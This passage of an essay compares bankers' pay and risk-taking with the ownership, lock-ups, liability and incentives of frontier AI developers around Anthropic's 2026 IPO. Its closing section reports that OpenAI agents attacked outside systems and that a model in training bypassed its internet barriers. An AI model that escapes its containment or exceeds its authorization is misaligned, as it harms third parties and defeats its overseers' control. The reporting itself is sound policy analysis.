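Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna's *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021) compares British banks with firms not subject to the Code, before and after it took effect. Afterwards, the banks contributed less to systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one bank spreads to the rest. Their chief executives also became more likely to leave without being forced out. The results support deferral, but regulators were also tightening capital rules and supervision in those years, and a comparison with firms that did not face those changes cannot fully separate their effects from the Code's. A bank may also become safer because its boldest managers leave, even if those who stay are no more careful.

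Since 2014 the European Union has limited senior bankers' bonuses to the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders agree. In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner studied European banks after the cap took effect. Banks made up for smaller bonuses by raising fixed pay. More executives left, mainly chief executives of banks that were doing badly. The economists found no reduction in risk at the banks, though they call their evidence on this point only suggestive.

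Theory gives little reason to expect a bonus cap to reduce risk-taking. A cap limits what an executive can gain in a good year, which reduces the temptation to gamble. But he keeps the salary that replaces the bonus however the bank performs, and the bank can't cancel it three years later. The cap therefore shrank the part of pay that the other rules had put at risk. British regulators used this argument when they abolished their version of the cap at the end of October 2023.

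Two years later, British regulators also loosened the rules on deferring bonuses. Under changes announced in October 2025, the most senior bankers wait four years for the last of a deferred bonus, roughly half as long as before, and can receive part of it from the first year. Bonuses can still be clawed back. The EU kept its bonus cap when it revised its banking law in 2024, and requires large banks to defer at least 40% of bonuses for four years, or five for top managers.

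The United States has no comparable rule. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told six federal agencies to forbid incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies were supposed to finish in 2011, but they proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 and never adopted them. In 2024 four of the six proposed another version, without the Federal Reserve or the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the FDIC dropped it in 2025. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must now recover bonuses based on accounts they later had to correct, but a bank that reported its profits accurately and then failed would not have to recover any bonuses under that requirement.

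### More of the same stake or liability beyond it

Most of these pay rules make a banker hold the same kind of stake for longer. That can reduce the cash-out problem, but in Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro's model it does nothing about risk-shifting. A clawback is closer to double liability because it takes back money the banker has already received, though only if the bank uses it and he still has the money.

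Historical studies link caution to liability for more than a banker's stake more often than studies of 2008 link it to larger shareholdings. New England bankers kept their shares but took more risk when the law protected their household wealth. No study has varied both kinds of exposure at the same banks, which would be the proper test. The historical studies are also not fully independent, because Peter Koudijs co-wrote the ones on New England, the Depression and the Dutch bank.

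New England banks of the 1870s were also very different from Lehman Brothers. They were mostly small and local, and a manager could know his borrowers. Deposits had no federal insurance, so the risk that frightened depositors would withdraw their money also restrained him. His personal fortune might cover a noticeable part of the bank's debts, and creditors could easily find him. A modern executive usually has a company insurance policy that pays many claims against him, and he can use trusts to shield his wealth from creditors, as marital property laws did for the New England bankers.

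The old double liability rule, as worded, would have little effect now. The par value of a bank's shares was once close to what shareholders had paid in, but modern companies set it at almost nothing. Lehman's shares had a par value of ten cents, so Richard Fuld would have owed about $1.1 million on the 10.9 million shares he had left. If the rule had instead charged him half of those shares' peak market value, he would have owed as much as he had taken out in total through bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2006. That would still have repaid less than a thousandth of Lehman's $613 billion of debts.

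## What people at frontier AI companies own and when they can sell

Researchers could look up bank executives' stakes because their banks were listed companies. The leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were private and published little about who owned them. That changed for Anthropic with its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. Its founders held stakes roughly twenty times as large as those of James Cayne and Richard Fuld.

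### The founders of Anthropic

Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 of their roughly 240 million shares in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each received about $280 million before tax for 1.4% of their shares. The table compares what Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept with the median figures for bank chief executives before the crisis.

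| | Median bank chief executive, end of 2006 | Dario Amodei, at the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | $35.6m | $19.7bn |
| Stake as a multiple of the year's pay | About 8 | About 1,100 |
| Part of the company | 1.0% | About 1.8% |
| Dollar incentive | $468,000 | About $197m |

He owns 3.2% of the Class A shares, a figure that press reports often give as his share of the whole company. His share of the whole company is smaller because Amazon and Google hold large blocks of another class. The value of his stake also changes quickly. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). On 24 November the price fell below $83. Each $1 change in the price changes the value of his stake by $237 million.

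That theory depends most on what the founders own outside Anthropic, which no company filing shows. Counting only his IPO proceeds, Amodei's outside wealth is well below about 5% of his stake, the level at which the executive with logarithmic utility began to gamble. But logarithmic utility depends only on proportional changes in wealth, so falling from $20 billion to $280 million counts as almost being ruined. Few people would feel almost ruined with $280 million, so the calculation probably overstates how much founders this rich fear losing their shares.

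Vesting hardly restrains the founders either. Financial Express reports that at the end of 2025 Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each had 1,717,000 unvested share units, less than 1% of their holdings. The board granted them more in 2026, which vest if they stay and the IPO takes effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Neither condition concerns safety, just as Silicon Valley Bank's pay plan included no measure of risk. The American rule on recovering bonuses when a company corrects its accounts now covers Anthropic too, but it would not apply to pay for launching a harmful model.

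Anthropic says it awards equity to align executives with long-term shareholder value, a reason Jensen and Murphy might have given. In October it also promised the founders up to two years' salary, and faster vesting of some awards, if they lose their jobs in certain circumstances. The cash, based on a salary of $1.38 million, is too small compared with their other wealth to affect their decisions.

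### Shares meant for charity

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026) estimated the pledge's value from the last private share price in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. At the IPO price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

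About half of Anthropic's employees also pledge shares through a donation program. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline.

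A founder who keeps the pledge has much less personal money at stake than the table suggests. Amodei would keep about $3.9 billion of his remaining $19.7 billion. The other $15.8 billion still gives him a reason to want a high share price, because a higher price would let him give away more.

The pledge may weaken the fear of loss that makes a large owner careful. A second billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort, but it can pay for nearly as many vaccines as the first. Someone who thinks of his shares as future donations may accept gambles that he would refuse with his own savings. He may also care more than most executives about harm to strangers, which models of bankers' risk-taking leave out. Nobody has measured either effect at an AI company.

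### Votes that do not depend on shares

Anthropic's seven founders control the company through Founder LLC rather than through their own shareholdings. They are the members of Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Whether this arrangement ends depends on how many founders remain in Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they still own. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears.

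The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get votes on such questions almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

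Anthropic's public shareholders could not force it to take more risks by voting, even if they wanted it to, as the shareholder-demand explanation supposes bank investors did. The company warned them that its decisions might conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors can apply pressure in other ways. For example, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

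### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for a set period after an IPO, called a lock-up. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table combines the calendar in the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* with the prospectus terms in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The quantities are the most that holders may sell.

| Date | Who can sell | Shares released, at most |
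|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees, former employees and directors other than founders, up to 10% of their holdings | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | Smaller holders, including staff | 303 million each time |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | The same group | 353 million each time |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | Existing holders under the staged terms | 1.7 billion |
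| After first-quarter results, or by 17 May 2027 | Most remaining holders; founders up to 29% | 3 billion |
| After third-quarter results, or by 18 November 2027 | Founders and other large holders | 1.9 billion |

If 315 million shares are a tenth of what the first group holds, the group has more than three billion shares, worth about $260 billion at the offer price. Former employees own some of those, and Anthropic has not published how the rest are divided among its roughly 5,300 staff. If current staff held only half of the group's shares, their average holding would be worth about $25 million, not far below the stake of the median bank chief executive in 2006. A few enormous holdings may raise that average, but many people well below the top evidently have a great deal of money tied to the share price. Studies of banks rarely had data on employees at that level.

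These terms let employees sell much sooner than the five-year rule at Bear Stearns and Lehman did, but Anthropic limits how they sell. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff can sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. They must then use trading plans that fix the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between adopting a plan and selling.

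A 60-day wait would have prevented Greg Becker's sale at Silicon Valley Bank, which came 32 days after he adopted his plan. It would help much less with a danger that takes years to appear. An employee who helps release a model in 2027 could sell most of his shares long before anyone discovers a serious flaw in it.

Some staff had sold shares before the IPO. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* took these terms from The Information. The Amodeis each received $1.15 million from a buyback that June. Someone who sold the full $2 million gave up shares that would have been worth roughly $30 million at the IPO price. Unlike at Bear Stearns, where selling early turned out to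 be wise, early sellers at Anthropic have so far missed large gains, which may make the remaining holders more reluctant to sell.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic depends far less on borrowing than the banks of 2006 did. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its debts include $42 billion of notes to the chipmaker Broadcom, which cover its rent for chips. The 9% interest on these notes is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade.

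Anthropic has also promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must pay $69.8 billion of this within a year, slightly more than four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic must pay for much of the computing whether or not it uses it, so these commitments could bankrupt the company if sales fell far short of its plans. Although they are not loans, since Anthropic will receive computing in return, they would then act like debt, and a founder might prefer a gamble on a new model to a slow failure. If the company failed, Google and Amazon would lose money as both suppliers and shareholders.

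IBTimes Australia, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports a warning in the prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure. Because of limited liability, the founders would not have to pay for this harm to the public beyond losing the value of their shares.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with regulators, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year. Until it publishes the prospectus, information about its ownership comes from its own statements and the press.

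OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In a restructuring completed in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. OpenAI announced that the foundation held about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, which presumably reduced all these percentages.

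Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none in the restructuring. The prospectus would show whether that has changed. He has large investments elsewhere, some in companies that do business with OpenAI, so he still has reason to care about its success. But for years he ran OpenAI with no direct stake, while the man running the other company had a very large one. No two leading banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample differed so sharply in this respect.

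OpenAI's staff hold equity, and the company has let them sell it without an IPO. In October 2025, news organizations citing unnamed sources reported that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Business Insider, also citing an unnamed source, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI planned another sale at $852 billion. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that by November OpenAI had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

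OpenAI depends on raising such sums. In June, Christopher called the company far from profitable in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* and noted reports that it would spend over $100 billion more than it takes in by 2029. Shareholders cannot demand their money back overnight, as Bear Stearns's lenders in effect did, but managers who need new investors every year have a strong reason to keep showing them progress.

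### SpaceX, Google and Meta

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Forbes then estimated that he owned about 43% of the combined company. SpaceX went public in June at about $1.77 trillion, and existing shareholders sold nothing in the offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. New shares will have reduced Musk's percentage a little, but even 40% would be worth about $700 billion at that valuation. His stake also depends on rockets and satellites, so it would still have value if Grok, the company's chatbot, failed.

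SpaceX paid Musk only $54,080 in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, it has also promised him restricted shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. So boards can make a large award depend on more than the share price. A condition about the safety of AI models would be harder to write, because meeting it would mean that something bad had not happened.

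AI researchers at Google and Meta receive shares in parent companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Even a very good or very bad model may change the value of those shares only modestly, and no single researcher can affect it much. Once the shares vest, staff can sell them on the stock market except when the company forbids trading. Google's parent, Alphabet, also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so its employees benefit when a rival succeeds.

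Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025, most of it for security. By a measure that counts changes in the value of his unvested shares, he earned $213.9 million. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so together they can outvote Pichai and outside investors. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls the company with about 60% of the votes.

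An owner can bear the cost of harm through the company, as happened at Meta. In August 2026, after resisting activist shareholders on children's safety for years, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. A 13% owner bears up to $2.3 billion of that. Zuckerberg's large stake evidently did not lead Meta to avoid the problem.

### Equity and speaking out

An equity stake can also affect whether employees warn others about a danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit papers promising never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, which he described as roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

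Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then told former employees that it would not do so and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had been willing to lose, but others had signed while they still thought they could lose theirs. Their stakes had given them a reason to keep quiet about risks, the opposite of what advocates of skin in the game hope for.

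Ordinary vesting can have a similar effect without any rule about speech, because people who leave normally lose their unvested equity. In September 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the company, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

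## How far the bank findings apply to AI developers

Some people expect AI developers to be careful because a disaster would ruin the developers too. Others once trusted bankers for the same reason. On 29 September 2026 leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board, but it sets no penalties. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argued that the market would enforce it, because companies that release unsafe AI risk lawsuits, lost customers and "investor backlash".

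Others base the argument on survival instead of money. *Focusing on longevity research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the people who might get everyone killed by making AI more capable "don't want to die" either. In that sense, their most basic goal has always matched everyone else's, and the author finds it tragic that they take the risk anyway. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose views appear in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, was more hopeful. He assumed that developers will obviously try to build systems that do what people want.

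Critics reply that developers would bear only a small part of the harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute, told the Associated Press that the race between companies drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). He wants strong legal liability and regulation instead.

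A few writers have compared AI developers with bankers. Chatwell, who used to work in banking, recalls that regulators added capital rules after competition had pushed banks' risk-taking out of control, and he sees the same forces at the leading AI companies. *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026) finds that an older TED talk's warning about the 2008 crisis describes today's AI leaders well. These comparisons concern rules and behavior in general, not executives' shareholdings. Nobody appears to have repeated the bank studies with executives at AI companies, so applying the findings to them means reasoning by analogy.

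### Less debt than a bank, but less experience of disaster

The findings that depend on banks' use of borrowed money apply least well to AI developers. The table compares the features that matter most for risk-taking. Its last column is an inference from the theory and evidence on banks.

| | Large banks before 2008 | Frontier AI companies in 2026 | Likely effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
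| Debt | Borrowed money paid for more than nine-tenths of assets | Shareholders' money, or a parent company's profits, pays for much more | More caution about ordinary business losses |
| Public guarantees | Deposit insurance, and hope of a rescue | No deposit insurance, though some people expect a rescue | More caution, unless investors count on the rescue |
| Others who could lose | Mostly lenders and taxpayers | Possibly anyone | Less caution about harm to outsiders |
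| Executives' public statements | Mostly confident | Repeated warnings of catastrophe | More caution, if they act on the warnings |
| Record of past losses | Decades of data on loans | Small incidents, but no catastrophe | Greater danger of misjudging the risk |

An AI company that spends $50 billion on a bad model mostly wastes its shareholders' money. Its founders have good reason to avoid that, just as shareholders of a bank with little debt would refuse the gamble in the earlier two-plan example. Large commitments to buy computing power could weaken this incentive.

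The government might also rescue a failing AI company. West Hawaii Today's *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario* (2024) pointed out that businesses and government services had quickly come to rely on a few companies' models, and predicted that the public would have to rescue those companies if they got into trouble. But a rescue would encourage developers who own shares to take risks only if it protected shareholders, and the government could keep a model running without protecting them.

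AI developers' lack of a past catastrophe to study may matter more than either difference. Lenders had data on millions of mortgages and still misjudged what would happen if house prices fell across the country. AI developers do have many smaller failures to study. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* notes that companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of incidents by late September. These incidents may show where safeguards fail, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. A decade without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the risk is low either, because an event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years.

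### When shareholders gain from a catastrophic risk

Risk-shifting is possible even at a company with no debt, if the company can harm people who never dealt with it. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model. There is a 1% chance that the model causes $10 trillion of harm to other people and leaves the company worthless. Otherwise the company's value rises by 5%. (The figures are invented, and leave out the benefits to users.)

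| Change, $bn | Catastrophe (1%) | No catastrophe (99%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | −1,000 | +50 | +39.5 |
| Everyone else | −10,000 | 0 | −100 |
| Total | −11,000 | +50 | −60.5 |
| A founder with 2% of the shares | −20 | +1 | +0.79 |

Shareholders gain $39.5 billion on average while other people lose $100 billion. The founder gains $0.79 billion, and doubling the founder's stake would double that gain. Other people bear losses as a bank's lenders do, but they never agreed to lend and cannot ask for more interest when they notice a risk.

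Shareholders would favor the release as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 4.8%. With everyone's losses included, the release is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.45%. Between those two levels, a company that acted purely in its shareholders' interest would make the world worse off. Large benefits to users would raise the 0.45% threshold, but shareholders would still have no reason to consider the harm to victims.

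Fear of losing his stake might still restrain the founder, as it restrained some bankers in the theory. But if his utility were logarithmic, he would favor the release once he had about $170 million outside the company. Each of Anthropic's founders received about $280 million before tax from its IPO. A founder who disliked losses more strongly, with a utility of −1/wealth, would oppose the release unless he had about $5.3 billion outside the company. A large stake could therefore protect the public if its owner were very cautious, even though the shareholders as a group wanted the risk.

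### Charging companies for harm they cannot pay for

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for about $20 billion, a sum that insurers could mostly or entirely cover. Anthropic now has enough cash to pay that itself. Limited liability therefore does little to protect shareholders from losses of this size, which gives them a reason to prevent such accidents.

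A larger disaster could do more damage than the developer is worth. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's value at $800 billion. Even at its IPO price, it was worth about $1.1 trillion, little more than a fifth of the damage.

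Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has studied what courts could do about such cases, argued in Noema that beyond a certain point a company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might cause. In the example above, shareholders expect to gain $39.5 billion whether the catastrophe costs other people $10 trillion or $50 trillion. Larger damages would not change this, because the shareholders already lose their entire stake if the catastrophe happens.

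In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for accidents that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. The company would pay for the risk it had created as well as the harm it had done, before a catastrophe happened and while it still had money.

Suppose the new model in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger, and that the company keeps its gain except for any damages it pays. An award of about $200 billion for each such accident would cancel the shareholders' expected gain. An award of $450 billion would charge them for all the expected harm that the company could not pay for after a catastrophe. If the chance of a small accident were below about 4%, shareholders would still gain on average even if a court took the whole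 company every time. The proposal therefore works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes and courts will award sums far above the actual harm.

American law does not yet allow this. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, as the owner of a pet tiger does when it bites a neighbor. By February 2026, he had added to his proposal compulsory insurance that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

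Legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less from lawsuits, which they think should mostly fill gaps until the government has proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, models AI liability on nuclear power. Developers would have strict but limited liability for the worst accidents and would have to insure against it. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and to lobby for stricter rules. In another paper, Trout proposes a government program that charges developers a fee for each large training run based on its risk. Like John, Saunders and Senbet's plan for deposit insurance, this program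 requires someone to estimate the risk before any loss has occurred.

Another proposal, published in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare, would make frontier AI companies share any catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay. This would not further deter a company on the verge of ruining itself, but it would give its rivals a strong reason to monitor it, much as shareholders of Swedish banks with unlimited liability monitored their managers.

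All these plans make the company pay, whereas the New England bankers took more risk when the law protected their household wealth. Personal liability for AI founders could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but under logarithmic utility even a modest amount could change a founder's decision. The founder in the example favors the release if he has $280 million elsewhere. He would oppose it if he personally owed a little over $100 million after a catastrophe, about one hundred-thousandth of the harm, and could not shelter the money. This result depends heavily on the utility function, and a personal insurance policy covering the liability would remove the deterrent.

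### Selling before the harm appears

The cash-out explanation applies to AI if a model's success raises the company's share price before the model's dangers become public. Insiders may well learn of some dangers first. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Months would give an employee time to sell shares in a buyback or, at a listed company, on the market.

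How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If an AI agent attacks another company's computers, the victim may notice within days. But if a thief copies a model and waits, or if developers use a flawed model to build its successors, the damage may come years later. If such a danger has a 2% chance of coming to light each year, there is about a 90% chance that it will still be hidden after five years, so even the five-year wait at Bear Stearns and Lehman would usually be too short.

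Boards could make staff wait longer for their shares to vest or cancel unvested shares after a serious incident, but this would help mainly with dangers that appear before the shares vest. Cancellation could also give staff a reason to hide an incident until then. Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI shows how easily a threat to people's equity can discourage them from speaking up.

Share sales are weak evidence of what AI leaders believe. Anthropic's founders sold 1.4% of their shares in the IPO. They may have sold so little because they were confident in the company, because they wanted to avoid alarming investors, or because of the terms of the offering. Studies of bank executives could compare sales across dozens of banks and several years, but no similar record exists yet for AI companies.

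Selling shares early can make AI developers less afraid of lawsuits, a collapse in the share price or harm to strangers, but the money would be useless to them in a disaster that killed them.

### What investors and competitors reward

Under the shareholder-demand explanation, investors should punish an AI company for slowing down. The first test at a listed company was ambiguous. Amodei revealed on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and the shares rose about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, so careful readers already knew about it. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to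 competitors and reduce revenue.

OpenAI's investors did not abandon it after its pauses either. In late September, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By mid-November, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Investors may have lowered their price because of the pauses or the delayed IPO, but many other things affect an AI company's value, and the higher figure was only a reported target.

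A complete halt might provoke a stronger reaction. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* is part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. It claims that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. This is a guess about what investors would do. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, so they could not blame shareholders to the same extent.

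Competition can produce the same risk-taking without any shareholder asking for it. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the chief executives of AI companies think they are a few years from building something that scares them. He thinks they would like someone to stop the race but generally don't believe that is possible.

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that Anthropic's own racing also pushes its rivals to race.

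Neither company's leaders now claim that their own incentives are enough. Amodei argued in a November essay that only a law can ensure that every company complies, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He wants government-approved auditors, independent evaluators who work inside the companies as supervisors do at banks, and a regulator with the power to ban dangerous releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that without common rules a careful company would lose out to a careless one. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. But if Amodei means what he says, he does not think that stakes like his own, worth about $20 billion, will keep the industry safe.

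### A disaster that nobody could sell out of

Three of the four explanations for the banking crisis depend on the executive keeping something when his bank fails. Under risk-shifting he keeps his other wealth, and under the cash-out explanation he keeps the money from earlier sales. An executive who gives in to shareholders keeps his job until the bank fails and can hope to find another afterward. An executive at an AI developer would keep nothing if an AI disaster killed him, so these three explanations are much weaker in his case. Only the fourth, mistaken belief, applies in full, because he can still misjudge how likely the disaster is.

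AI developers have the strongest possible reason to estimate a risk correctly if it could kill them, but that doesn't give them the evidence they need to do so. Securitization managers had their own homes at stake and still bought more property at the top of the market. They could check house prices every month, whereas nobody can observe how often a kind of AI system that does not yet exist causes extinction.

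Convenience can distort the estimate too. awestover argues in *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that companies would find it extremely convenient to believe their systems are safe, and so would look for arguments to continue rather than to stop. A researcher who decided the systems were unsafe might have to give up a job he enjoys, along with its money and prestige. Equity makes this worse because its holders have more money to lose if they conclude that the work should stop. The experiment with Indian loan officers, who rated loans as less risky when bad loans cost them less, suggests that pay can distort judgments of risk, but nobody has repeated it with a danger to the officer's own life.

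Unlike the bankers, AI leaders describe the danger openly. According to Basu, Anthropic told investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its leaders could not plausibly claim later that they had never considered the possibility. If they are wrong, they are wrong about how large the risk is or how well they can control it. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Zvi complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on interviews by Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have found some unreleased models harder to control than earlier ones.

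The studies of bankers' homes have no equivalent for AI developers. A banker who expected a crash could protect himself by selling his house, but nothing a developer could buy or sell would protect him from extinction. His private finances therefore cannot show whether he believes his own warnings.

Some developers might also knowingly accept a fatal risk. Suppose a founder puts the chance of a fatal disaster at 10% if his company continues, and at 9% if it stops and its rivals go on. If he stopped, he would lose his company and reduce his risk of death by only one percentage point. He might even think the risk would rise if only less careful people continued the work. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes this reasoning from the position of an OpenAI researcher who expects someone to destroy the world anyway and can earn a very high salary in the meantime, though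 it calls the explanation somewhat overdone. This reasoning has no exact parallel among bankers, because their own banks could often have survived if they had stayed out of subprime mortgages. A developer who hopes that AI will cure diseases or greatly extend life might also accept some chance of dying sooner.

In such cases, a larger equity stake would be irrelevant or harmful. The developer is already risking his life, so shares cannot add much to what he could lose, but they do increase what he would gain if the gamble succeeds.

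### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 provide the first evidence of what AI companies do when caution has a downside for them. OpenAI acted first. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development for safety reasons.

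On 20 September a model in training bypassed the barriers between it and the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites a November company statement. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and had by then cut off these models' internet access during training. In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and on 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

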